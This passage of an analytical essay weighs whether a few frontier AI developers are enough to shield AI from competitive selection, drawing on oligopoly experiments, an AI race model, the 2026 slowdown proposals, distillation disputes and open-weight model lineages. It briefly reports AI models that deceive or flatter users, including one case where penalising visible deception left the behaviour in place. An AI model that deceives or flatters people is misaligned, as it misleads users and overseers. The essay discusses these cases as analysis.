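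Boudry also argues that decades of selecting chess programs for strength have not made them harder to control, even though they now far outplay every grandmaster. He thinks deceptive behaviour lowers an AI's fitness, because developers respond by retraining the model and selecting against the behaviour in later releases.

The chess example shows that ability doesn't automatically bring a wish to escape, but chess is unusually easy for a breeder because winning is the whole aim and everyone can see who won. An assistant should also be honest when nobody can check its answer, and a score can't measure that directly.

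The argument about retraining holds for deception that developers notice. OpenAI, for example, removed its flattering model within days. But retraining can do harm when developers don't notice the deception, because penalising its visible signs may remove them and leave the behaviour, as happened in Google's small run.

So internal selection is artificial, and developers can correct it far faster than any animal breeder could. It can still produce traits that no developer wanted. Such traits don't refute the objection, since a breeder's mistakes aren't natural selection. But the expectation that AI will be safe because a few companies are steering it depends on those companies measuring what they care about.

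Cattle breeders could do this for the APAF1 mutation once they had a genetic test. A model's written reasoning can serve a similar purpose, but only while training neither rewards nor punishes what the model writes there.

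## Whether a few rivals compete less than many

A developer that can measure flattery accurately may still release a flattering model if it expects to lose customers otherwise. The concentration objection assumes that this pressure is weak at the frontier because few companies compete there. Hendrycks thinks it is strong enough to determine most of what developers choose. Economic research on markets with few firms supports each side under different conditions.

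### Choices made under pressure

Hendrycks thinks people often control AI only in name, because they have to compromise to stay competitive. If so, developers who steer AI are carrying out natural selection rather than replacing it, as in the Price equation example, where they copied the fastest-growing lineage.

Hendrycks finds support in the history of AI design. IBM's Deep Blue, which beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, followed explicit rules that people could inspect. AlphaZero, a later program, learned chess by playing against itself. It could easily have beaten Deep Blue and could also learn Go, but how it chose moves was much harder to understand. Hendrycks blames this loss of transparency on competition to build the most impressive models. But a developer with no rivals would probably also have preferred a program that played better and could learn other games,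 so it is hard to tell how much competition contributed.

Another of his examples is more relevant because it involves only two competitors. A government at war believes that giving its AI weapons more autonomy carries a 10 per cent risk of losing control of them, and that it will certainly lose the war if it doesn't. If autonomy would otherwise bring victory, the government will take the risk unless it considers losing control at least ten times as bad as losing the war. Competition between two sides can therefore be as intense as competition among many if the loser loses everything.

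AI companies are rarely in that position. OpenAI's revenue kept growing even as Anthropic overtook it. A company that can prosper in second place has some freedom to turn down a profitable change.

### Gaining by hurting rivals

The economist Milton Friedman conjectured that the firms that survive in a market are in effect those that maximise their profits. Schaffer (1989), in *Are profit-maximisers the best survivors?*, showed that this is not generally true when firms are large enough to have market power. Such a firm can give up some profit in a way that costs its rivals even more, which Schaffer calls spiteful behaviour. This lowers the firm's own chances of survival, but by less than it lowers its rivals' chances.

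A small example shows how spite works. Three firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make, and the price is 120 minus the total number of units they sell. Apesteguia, Huck and colleagues used these numbers in an experiment reported in *Imitation and the Evolution of Walrasian Behavior* (2007).

| Units sold | Price | First firm's profit | Profit of each other firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 each | 60 | 1,200 | 1,200 |
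| 30 each | 30 | 900 | 900 |
| First firm 40, others 30 | 20 | 800 | 600 |
| 40 each | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| First firm 30, others 40 | 10 | 300 | 400 |

When each firm sells 30 units, none can raise its profit by changing its own output alone. If the first firm sells 40, its profit falls by 100, but each rival's profit falls by 300, so the first firm's share of the industry's profit rises from a third to 40 per cent. If investors back whichever firm earns the most, the first firm has improved its prospects even though it earns less than before.

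The first firm can do this only because it is big enough to move the price. In a market with 11 firms, the equivalent move would cost each rival about 9 per cent of its profit instead of 33 per cent, and with hundreds of firms the effect would almost disappear. In this respect, each competitor is more dangerous to the others when there are fewer of them. For example, a rich AI developer could sell access to its models below cost and wait for poorer rivals to run out of money.

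### Copying the most profitable firm

Firms can reach the same result without meaning to hurt anyone. In 1997 the economist Fernando Vega-Redondo proved that if firms in such a market copy whichever firm earned the most in the previous round, they end up at the perfectly competitive outcome, where the price just covers the cost of production. In the example, each of the three firms would sell 40 units and make no profit.

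The theorem assumes that the firms are identical, sell the same product and choose only how much to sell. As Schipper describes it, not every firm adjusts in every round, and firms occasionally make mistakes. These mistakes give the others something new to copy. All firms receive the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that sells the most earns the most. The others copy it, total sales rise and the price falls.

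Once there, the firms can't easily get back. If all three sell 40 units and one cuts back to 30, its profit rises from 0 to 300, but its rivals, which changed nothing, now earn 400 each. If the first firm judges only by who earned the most, it will return to 40. An AI developer that tested its models for longer might be in a similar position. If the extra tests prevented an accident that would have discredited the whole industry, the developer would be better off than before, but rivals that spent nothing on them would be better off still.

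Vega-Redondo's result holds for two firms as well as for 200, so it contradicts the inference that having few competitors makes competition weak. Because every firm stays in the market, the result describes natural selection among business practices rather than among firms. Its assumptions fit AI imperfectly. Frontier models differ in price and in how often they guess, so customers don't treat them as the same product. Developers can also consider more than last quarter's results.

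Apesteguia and colleagues showed that the theorem can fail if one firm has slightly lower fixed costs than the rest, even when its other assumptions hold. That firm can cut its output a little and still be the most profitable, so the others copy the cut. If firms can adjust their output finely enough, every level of output that they might share will occur some of the time in the long run. In simulations where firms tried something at random 10 or 20 per cent of the time, a small cost advantage for one firm raised profits by more than 35 per cent.

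People behaved differently from the simulated firms. Apesteguia's team had 45 students play in groups of three for 60 rounds. The students didn't know how their choices affected their earnings, but after each round they saw what the others had chosen and earned. In some groups, one player received a 50-point bonus each round, which worked like a cost advantage. Average output was 34.1 units without the bonus and 34.7 with it, and the most common choice in both cases was 40. Profits were about 40 per cent below what the players would have earned at 30 units each. Three competitors were enough for intense competition, whether or not they had equal costs.

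### Learning to hold back

Sixty rounds may have been too few. Friedman, Huck and colleagues (2013), in *From Imitation to Collusion*, ran similar markets with two or three players for 1,200 rounds of four seconds each. For the first 50 rounds the players competed as hard as in earlier experiments. Then they began to sell less. After about 100 rounds, output had often fallen to the level where no player could gain by changing only their own output, and it kept falling. Pairs came close to the output that maximised their joint profit, and groups of three went a long way towards it.

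The players had stopped copying the most profitable rival. Instead they tended to match what the others were doing and to repeat any change that had been profitable. When one player sold more, the others soon did too, which made the increase unprofitable. A player who then cut back could expect the others to follow.

The number of firms affects how easily they learn to collude. *Two are Few and Four are Many* reports some collusion in markets with two firms and none in markets with four or five. Some of these larger markets came close to perfect competition. Horstmann, Krämer and Schnurr (2018), in *Number Effects and Tacit Collusion in Experimental Oligopolies*, combined earlier experiments with two of their own and found that collusion without explicit agreement declined from two firms to three, and again from three to four.

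This is the best economic evidence for the concentration objection, but how well it applies to AI depends on how many developers count as frontier competitors. Three might learn to hold back, but eight almost certainly wouldn't without an explicit agreement. The players also had hundreds of chances to learn in a game that never changed. At five releases a year, AI developers would take ten years to get through even the first 50 rounds, when competition was still fierce, although they can adjust their prices more often.

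Rivals may also find it harder to keep holding back for the sake of safety than to keep limiting output. Firms that limit output keep the extra profit. Much of the benefit of safer AI would go to the public, so developers have less to gain from holding back.

### A race with one winner

The developer of the first extremely powerful AI might get nearly all the rewards, whereas a market rewards several firms at once. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race to build such an AI. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and µ, and chooses a safety level s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety. The team with the highest capability minus s builds its AI first. That AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

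A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for enmity. If e is 1, the team considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

In the simplest version, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. If one of n teams reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning instead of a rival is worth s × e, so the expected gain is εse/µ. But the team already had a 1/n chance of winning, and in that case the lower safety costs it ε/n. The gain and the loss balance when

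s = µ / (e × n)

If this is 1 or more, every team chooses complete safety. The number of teams and their enmity appear only as a product, so halving one has the same effect as halving the other. For example, two teams at full enmity are as dangerous as four at half enmity.

The next table gives the probability of disaster when µ is 1, calculated from the model's formulas, including those for better-informed teams.

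| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Everyone's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

In all these cases, having fewer teams reduces the danger, as the concentration objection implies. But two fully hostile teams that know their own capabilities still face a two-thirds chance of disaster. Having few competitors helps most when they care little about which of them wins.

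More surprisingly, teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own. A team that knows it is weak compensates by taking fewer precautions. When everyone's capability is public, the leader takes fewer precautions the smaller its lead over the second team, so a close race is more dangerous. Frontier AI is close to this last case, because firms such as Artificial Analysis publish scores soon after each release. Only four points separated the top three developers in November 2026.

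Adding teams can occasionally reduce the danger. If skill matters much more than cutting corners (µ = 6), enmity is 0.5 and each team knows only its own capability, the risk falls from about 2 per cent with two teams to 0.5 per cent with five. Only weak teams take risks in that case, and a weak team is less likely to win against four others than against one.

The model assumes a race with a single finishing line, in which every precaution slows a team down. Real developers release one AI model after another, and some precautions make an AI model more useful to customers. The race model also contains no natural selection, because its teams cut back on safety by anticipating what their rivals will do. So even if the strong version of the objection is right and natural selection hardly affects frontier AI models, competition could still make them dangerous.

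### Aviation and nuclear power

Competition has also made some technologies safer. Boudry and Friederich argue that airlines compete partly by publishing their safety records and investigating every accident thoroughly. Hendrycks also treats American aviation as a model for AI regulation, noting that deaths on commercial flights fell by 95 per cent in 20 years.

Boudry and Friederich's other example is nuclear power. Its safety standards rose over the decades, although early critics had predicted that companies competing to build cheap reactors quickly would let them slip. Nuclear power now causes very few deaths for the energy it produces, even counting accidents and waste, and some analysts think its safety rules have become excessive. Civilian reactors did help more countries build nuclear weapons in some early cases, as the critics had also feared, but governments have also offered help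 with peaceful nuclear technology to persuade others not to build weapons.

Airlines and nuclear power differ in who rewards safety. An airline passenger bears much of the risk of a crash and can choose another airline. Someone buying electricity usually can't tell which power station it came from, and the people most at risk from a reactor are its neighbors. Regulators therefore probably deserve more credit for safe reactors than customers do. AI is more like nuclear power when the potential victims are not its users, for example when a model helps someone attack a stranger's computer.

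Boudry and Friederich concede that AI may be harder to regulate than either industry because it is opaque and has many uses. A nuclear regulator can concentrate on known failures, such as a loss of coolant that melts the reactor core, and can limit weapons programmes by watching a few critical steps, such as uranium enrichment. AI could help someone make a biological weapon, concentrate political power or take control of computing resources, and it may pose risks that nobody has thought of.

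Boudry and Friederich don't think either difference would make AI selfish. They argue that because people use AI for so many purposes, many testers and regulators will examine it, and each will select against some kind of bad behaviour. This is a reasonable answer to Hendrycks's prediction of selfishness, but a model can be unsafe without being selfish, and many examiners can still miss the same problem.

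Aviation also had many accidents to learn from. Hendrycks says its rules "are written in blood" and wants AI to be regulated before accidents happen. Strong regulators are also partly responsible for both industries' safety records, so neither industry shows how a few companies would behave without them.

### Slowing down in 2026

In 2026 the frontier developers began to discuss slowing down. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares their position to the prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by continuing, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both slowed down.

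The rivals had little trouble agreeing in principle. On July 28, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier", Fortune (2026) reported. The signatories included Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, and Google DeepMind's head of AI safety and alignment. They asked the US government to help build the tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, but the statement didn't commit any of their companies to slowing down.

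At about the same time, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that a security breach had forced the company to pause its own training, and that developers might have to pace AI progress so that society could adapt. Leo Gao, who works at OpenAI, went further and called for coordination to slow the race, according to Axios.

Anthropic then slowed down on its own. On November 30 Amodei disclosed that it had delayed the main training run of its next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as saying that the delay will last at least six weeks, from November to January, and is mainly meant to improve the security of the model's weights and its alignment, meaning how well the model's behaviour matches what its developer intends. Amodei wrote that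 no safety incident had prompted the delay.

The median estimate from the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, is that the six-week delay postpones dangerous AI capabilities by only two to three days (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*). Lifland thinks this estimate is slightly too low. Anthropic's other research continues during the delay.

Amodei nevertheless calls six weeks very substantial, because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Both assessments can be right. If Anthropic is three months ahead of a rival, losing six weeks could erase nearly half its lead, even if dangerous AI arrives almost as soon as it otherwise would.

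The delay is evidence for the weak version of the objection, because a developer chose to follow its own standards even though this weakened its competitive position somewhat. A firm in Vega-Redondo's market would have had no profit to spare for this. But Anthropic had the highest-scoring model at the time, so its choice is weaker evidence that a company in third or fourth place could do the same. Nobody will know how much the delay hurt Anthropic until rivals have had time to exploit it.

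In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that competition can spread good practices as well as bad ones, which he calls a "Race to the Top". When recruits join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he reports that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He adds that this works best for the leading company. Similarly, in Apesteguia and colleagues' theory, rivals copy a firm's restraint only if that firm remains the most profitable. However, the students they studied didn't behave that way, and Amodei acknowledges that commercial pressure towards lower standards is "very real".

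He also proposes that developers wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to improve its successors. Lifland estimates that this would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. If the company kept to it while AI took over more and more of its research, the first delay would be about two weeks and the second about four, both far longer than the delay from the pause in training.

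Even developers with room to follow their own standards may set them too low. Lifland thinks making the risks very small would take many years of slower development and probably an agreement with China. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei gives little argument for his claim that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job.

### Agreeing on a limit

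OpenAI made its own proposal on the same day as Amodei's essay. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman suggested that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, The Next Web reported. The limits would change over time, and a developer would have to show that its safeguards were adequate before passing each one.

They suggested measuring ability by perplexity, which describes how well a model predicts text. A model with a perplexity of ten is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing among ten equally likely continuations, so lower is better. Anthropic's Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to manipulate. He also expected such a limit to push developers towards more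 reinforcement learning, which can improve a model's abilities without improving its predictions of text.

If Kaplan is right, a limit on perplexity would redirect competition instead of reducing it. Developers would favour improvements the measure left out, and these might include the most dangerous ones. The two companies exchanged proposals and figures within a week, which would have been harder with a hundred developers. But even after agreeing on a measure, each company would need a way to check that the others were keeping to the limit.

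### Antitrust law

Antitrust law exists to prevent competitors from agreeing to hold back a product. In the three-firm example, when all three firms cut output from 30 units each to 20, each firm's profit rises from 900 to 1,200, but the price doubles. Firms can coordinate such cuts more easily if they talk. Fonseca and Normann (2012), in *Explicit vs. Tacit Collusion*, found that firms in an experiment earned more when they could communicate, however many of them there were. A joint pause in AI development might be good for safety, but it would also keep better models from customers, and the companies could use the same conversations to discuss prices.

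Felstead (2026) warned in June that antitrust law might prevent the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. On September 18, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development, according to the Associated Press. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust exemption for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one. Most of the antitrust experts who answered a US Chamber of Commerce question in November opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

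The law thus weakens one of the main reasons to expect restraint from a small group of developers, that they can easily agree. A company can still legally delay its own model without consulting anyone, as Anthropic did, but its rivals can just as legally carry on.

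## How fast followers copy the leaders

A developer that delays its next model gives the developers behind it time to catch up. On November 4, 2026, Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which scored as well as Claude Fable 5.1, released by Anthropic 64 days earlier. Moonshot is a fast follower, a developer that reaches a leader's ability some months later and at lower cost, partly by copying. Followers add competitors, which complicates the concentration objection, but their copying also makes the competing models more alike.

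### Why a lead does not keep others out

Developers keep finding ways to train an equally good model with less computing power. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines results from many tests into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-4, released in March 2023, scored 126 and took an estimated 2.1 × 10²⁵ calculations to train. DeepSeek-V3, released in December 2024, scored 133 and took less than a sixth as many calculations. OpenAI had moved beyond GPT-4 by then, and its GPT-5, released in August 2025, scored 150. Training GPT-5 took roughly three times as much computing power as training GPT-4, according to a more speculative estimate.

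Pilz, Heim and Brown distinguish two effects of such savings. The access effect is that more developers can afford an ability that only the richest could before. The performance effect is that the developers with the most computing power can use the same savings to reach new abilities. A leader can therefore stay ahead for years without keeping any particular ability to itself for long. The newsletter Interconnects describes a similar market, in which open-weight models make a task very cheap once they can do it, while the best closed models (whose weights the developer keeps private) make more valuable tasks possible. According to the newsletter, this leaves open models "in a state of perpetual catch-up".

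Estimates of how fast the computing power needed for a given ability falls differ widely. The forum post *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* suggests that it might fall 60-fold each year. One participant in its discussion thought 16- to 26-fold was too high and threefold too low. At threefold, a developer with a tenth of the leader's computing power would need about 25 months to match today's best model. At 16-fold it would need ten months, and at 60-fold about seven. Followers have mostly been quicker than that, partly because their own computing power is growing and partly because they copy.

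### Borrowed methods and staff

In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (also called Z AI) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). The essay considers whether a developer with so much less to spend on computing can keep up by inventing better methods, copying the leaders' methods or training on the output of the leaders' models. Only inventing better methods could put it ahead of the leaders, and there is little reason to expect poorer developers to be better at that, according to the essay. Most computing at AI companies is used for experiments, and rich companies can run more of them. They also pay more, with junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earning about twice as much as those at DeepSeek after adjusting for the cost of living.

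Copying a method can be quick even when its inventor publishes little. Academics built a rival to AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months, knowing only its broad design. The rival scored 80 on a standard test, compared with AlphaFold 2's 90, and used perhaps half the computing power. After OpenAI announced o1, the first reasoning model, several developers produced their own within months. Knowing that an approach works helps, because a company will then put far more effort into it.

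Researchers who change employers take methods with them, for example from OpenAI to the French developer Mistral. But researchers also move from poorer companies to richer ones, and rich companies read the papers that poor ones publish. Borrowed methods therefore keep all the developers close together without favouring the poorer ones much. A borrowed method also takes time to use, so if a training run lasts three months, a follower that understood a leader's method on the day of release would still be three months late.

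### What distillation transfers

Distillation can be faster because it starts from a finished model. A follower sends the leader's model many thousands of prompts, keeps the useful answers and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Distillation originally meant training a smaller model on all the probabilities that a larger one assigns to possible next words. An outsider usually sees only the words the model produces, which contain less information.

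DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into several smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen family, using about 800,000 examples. The table, based on figures that Epoch AI collected, shows how much of R1's ability carried over. Active parameters are the weights a model uses for each word. MATH and AIME are sets of mathematics problems, and AIME is the harder of the two. GPQA is a set of graduate-level science questions.

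| Model | Active parameters | MATH | AIME | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 97.3% | 79.8% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 94.3% | 72.6% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 92.8% | 55.5% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 83.9% | 28.9% | 33.8% |

The smallest model kept most of R1's ability on the easier mathematics problems in MATH but lost most of it on harder ones. Its science score is not far above the 25 per cent expected from guessing on four-choice questions. A reader who looked only at the MATH score would think distillation had transferred nearly all of R1's ability.

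Epoch AI tentatively estimates that distillation can cut the computing power a follower needs several-fold across a broad range of abilities, but probably not tenfold. Distilled models tend to be worse at recalling facts. To make a good agent, a follower also has to do its own reinforcement learning and build its own practice tasks for it.

### The accusations of 2026

In February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) gives the following figures.

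| Developer | Exchanges with Claude | What the prompts were for |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Over 150,000 | Reasoning, grading answers, rewording politically sensitive replies |
| Moonshot | Over 3.4 million | Agents, coding, data analysis, computer use, vision |
| MiniMax | Over 13 million | Coding agents, use of software tools |

Some prompts asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which would give DeepSeek step-by-step material to train on. Others asked Claude to score answers against a list of criteria. DeepSeek could then use the scores as rewards, so Claude's judgement would influence which of the new model's habits survived training.

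If each exchange is roughly 10,000 tokens, as Epoch AI assumes, MiniMax collected about 130 billion tokens, more than 30 times what DeepSeek needed to distil R1. By the same estimate, DeepSeek collected about 1.5 billion tokens from Claude, which seems too few to explain much of its success.

Anthropic told US senators that Alibaba's Qwen laboratory had used 25,000 fake accounts for nearly 29 million exchanges with Claude between April and June (Constantin, 2026, *Anthropic accuses Alibaba of running largest distillation campaign against Claude*). In September, OpenAI accused Moonshot of wide-scale distillation (Ruberry, 2026, *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models*). The same month, the NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) named six firms in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z AI. The agencies dated the activity back to at least late 2024 and called distillation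 the core of these firms' development strategy.

Tian Feng, formerly of the Chinese AI company SenseTime, regards Anthropic's distillation accusation against Alibaba as an attempt to "kick away the ladder" and points out that distillation is common throughout the industry. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times quoted him in *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* (Chen and Zhang, 2026). Alibaba had not answered a request for comment when the article was published. When US officials made similar claims about Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July, outside researchers replied that evidence was lacking, and some credited the model's technical innovations (Shen, 2026, *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3*).

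The two sides are partly arguing about different things. Anthropic traced accounts through internet addresses, payment patterns and data that matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. That is fairly good evidence that the queries took place, though Anthropic competes with these firms and supports the export controls that limit their access to chips. It doesn't show how much of the finished models' ability came from Claude. The agencies' word "core" is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's observation that MiniMax and Zhipu use far more computing power on experiments than on final training runs, because a company that mostly copied wouldn't need so many experiments.

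Leaders have few good ways to stop distillation. Felstead expects any restriction short of a ban to have limited effect, because Chinese customers already pay grey-market resellers for access to American models, and the resellers' logs of those conversations are ready-made training data. A leader can withhold its strongest models, but it then loses the sales, and even this may not fully prevent distillation. Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes notable misuse of Claude over nine months, and the only case that involved a Fable- or Mythos-class model was distillation.

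### How far behind the followers are

Most measurements of the lag compare open-weight models with closed ones. This division largely matches the one between followers and leaders, though some followers keep their weights private.

For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, Epoch AI took the best open-weight model available and found the most recent date on which the leading model was not significantly better. The average gap was four months, or eight points on the index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This method is generous to followers, because an open-weight model counts as level if it comes out ahead in just 5 per cent of the resampled sets of test results. If the open-weight model must score higher outright, the lag grows to six months.

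Raschka instead measured the lag on the day each model's weights became public, counting back to the first publicly available closed model with an equal or higher score. He used scores from Artificial Analysis's Progress Index, which keeps the same scale over time.

| Model | Developer | Weights public | Days behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | Meta | July 2024 | 71 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | January 2025 | 130 |
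| Kimi K3 | Moonshot | 2026 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Moonshot | November 2026 | 64 |
| Ergo | Amazon | December 2026 | 175 |

A follower's lag is smallest on the day it is released, then grows by a day each day until a better open-weight model appears. Kimi K3.1 Pro's lag had grown to 93 days by December 3, when it scored 337 and the leader, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 368.

The gap has shown no clear trend since 2024. Epoch AI's average lag was three months for January 2023 to October 2025 and rose to four months in early 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) puts the gap on September 1 at five index points, below the average of eight, and notes that it resets with every round of releases. *How far behind are open models?* finds that the gap was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, but R1 has the second-longest lag in Raschka's list. The choice of tests and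 dates can therefore reverse the apparent trend.

The measured lag also depends on the choice of tests. *How far behind are open models?* estimates it at four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones, whose questions developers can't see. Followers may tune their models to the public tests. Raschka notes that leaders may also have reached a given score earlier than the public record shows, because they don't release everything they have. Both would make the measured lag shorter than the real one.

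### More rivals and less time

Followers add competitors. According to Mozilla, the top four models on Artificial Analysis's index on September 1, 2026 were closed and the next four were open, and the best open model was three points behind the leader at 60 per cent of its price. In the market experiments, groups of three firms sometimes learned to compete less aggressively, but groups of four or five did not. If followers count as competitors, frontier AI already has too many for such restraint to seem likely without an explicit agreement.

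None of the followers has taken the lead. Epoch AI reports that every model at the frontier of its index since 2023 has been American, and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. The premise that few developers can build frontier models is therefore safest if "frontier" means only the very best models.

How much time followers leave for restraint is harder to judge. Anthropic's six-week delay is about two-thirds of the 64 days that separated Kimi K3.1 Pro from Fable 5.1. But those 64 days measure how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability. The pseudonymous analyst scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present ability. The second period depends on the follower's computing power and staff, and a follower could be two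 months behind by the first measure and a year behind by the second.

The pressure on a leader that wants to pause also depends on how its followers catch up. A developer that relied entirely on Claude's answers could catch up with Anthropic but not overtake it, and would run out of new abilities to copy soon after Anthropic stopped releasing models. OpenAI and Google could overtake Anthropic because they don't need Claude to make progress. So if distillation is the core of the Chinese firms' strategy, those firms put less pressure on the leader than the same number of independent rivals would. If they mostly do their own research, as their spending on experiments suggests, they would keep advancing through a pause. American officials who stress how much Chinese firms copy are therefore arguing, perhaps without intending to, that the leader would lose less of its lead by pausing.

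### Abilities without safeguards

Anthropic writes that models built through illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the safeguards of the original, such as refusals to help with biological weapons. According to ASIS, an association of security professionals, a White House memo goes further and says that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately strip out security protocols. Anthropic gives no measurements for its claim. A direct test would measure how often a model refuses dangerous requests before and after its developer trains it on Claude's answers, and compare both rates with Claude's.

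The way distillation works makes the claim plausible. A model learns from the answers it is trained on, and the prompts in Anthropic's account were mostly about coding, reasoning and tool use. Such conversations contain few refusals. A habit common in ordinary answers, such as flattery or overusing certain phrases, would appear in the data thousands of times. Distillation should therefore copy a model's everyday habits more reliably than its behavior in rare and dangerous situations, unless the follower asks for examples of that behavior.

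DeepSeek's prompts about censorship are an example of a follower choosing its own values. Anthropic says DeepSeek had Claude write harmless replies to questions about dissidents and party leaders, probably to train its own models to steer conversations away from those subjects. If so, DeepSeek used Claude's skill with language to teach its models a rule that Anthropic had not set.

Dangerous abilities reach the followers, though more slowly than general ability. Barry found in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that Z AI's GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. Britain's AI Security Institute estimated the lag at four to seven months, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026). In an experiment listed in Epoch AI's *Open-weight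 models*, GLM-5.3 created working attacks on the Firefox browser, for about $1,000 each, from fixes that had been published but not yet sent to users.

The longer lag in cybersecurity may mean that the leaders' safeguards slow followers down even if followers don't inherit them, because a model that refuses to write attacks gives distillers no attacks to train on. But the lag may have other causes, since Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in a test of assembling IKEA furniture, which models have no reason to refuse. When a follower's weights are open, its safeguards, inherited or not, do little to restrain users, because anyone who downloads the model can remove them.

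### Tangled family trees

Boudry and Friederich think copying between families of AI models weakens the Darwinian process. Selection among families works only if a successful model's descendants resemble it more than they resemble its rivals. If a new model learned coding from Claude and its style from Gemini, we can infer less about it from the success or failure of its own ancestors.

Some AI developers may be training their models on the output of competitors' models. One technique for tracing these relationships compares the words and phrases that each model overuses and arranges the models in a tree, though shared vocabulary can't establish which model copied the other. Based on these patterns, DeepSeek might have switched from training on OpenAI's models to training on Gemini. Epoch AI is unsure how much weight to give this evidence, and also mentions suggestions that Anthropic has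 trained on DeepSeek's output.

Copying soon weakens selection, even when it is slower than in the flattery example. Suppose each family closes 30 per cent of its gap with the leader on some trait every generation, and that growth rises in proportion to the trait. The differences between families then shrink by 30 per cent each generation, and the selection term in Price's equation falls by about half, because it depends on the square of those differences. After three generations it is about 12 per cent of its original size. This supports the strong version of the objection, at least for selection among whole families.

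But selection can still act on whatever is copied between families, which *Darwin's LLMs* calls replicators. Bacteria pass genes for antibiotic resistance to other species, which badly tangles their family tree, but selection for resistance still acts strongly on those genes. In AI, selection could act on a way of planning a coding task that passes from Claude to Kimi and Qwen.

People at the follower firms choose what to copy, so this is artificial selection. But their choices are poor evidence for the weak version of the objection, because a follower that copies whatever has already succeeded lets the market set its direction, as in the flattery example. A follower can change what it copies much faster than any developer releases models. When Anthropic released a new Claude in the middle of MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half of its queries to the new model within 24 hours.

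## Open weights, modified copies and agents built on shared models

When a follower publishes its weights, anyone who downloads them can make a new variant. One reply to the concentration objection is that it covers only the original models. A few families can have millions of descendants that the original developers don't steer. The reply works only if selection among those descendants changes something important, and their number alone isn't enough to establish that.

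### Two million models and their parents

Most open-weight models are available on Hugging Face, a website for sharing models and data. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (2025), Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg analysed the records of 1.86 million models there. People who upload a modified model can tag it with the name of the model it came from, and the team used these tags to draw family trees. A descendant may be a fine-tuned copy, a quantised copy (the same weights stored less precisely to run on cheaper hardware), an adapter (a small set of extra weights that changes the original's behaviour) or a merger of several models.

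One of IBM's Granite models had 146 descendants in this record. Of its 18 direct offspring, 13 were quantised copies, and only two, both fine-tuned, had offspring of their own. Some models in other families are nearly 40 generations from the original, but most lines are much shorter. The team counted 191,072 fine-tuning links between parent and offspring, but only 40,922 chains of grandparent, parent and offspring. Each model in these trees has one parent, so about four in five fine-tuned copies came directly from a model with no recorded parent. Selection builds up complex traits by repeatedly selecting among variants of earlier survivors, but most of these lines end before a second round.

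Laufer and colleagues compared related models by treating each model's record on the site as its DNA. The record lists details such as licence, languages and task. Two records scored as similar if they shared many terms, with rare terms counting for more. Members of the same family were much more alike than random pairs, so Lewontin's retention condition holds, at least for these labels.

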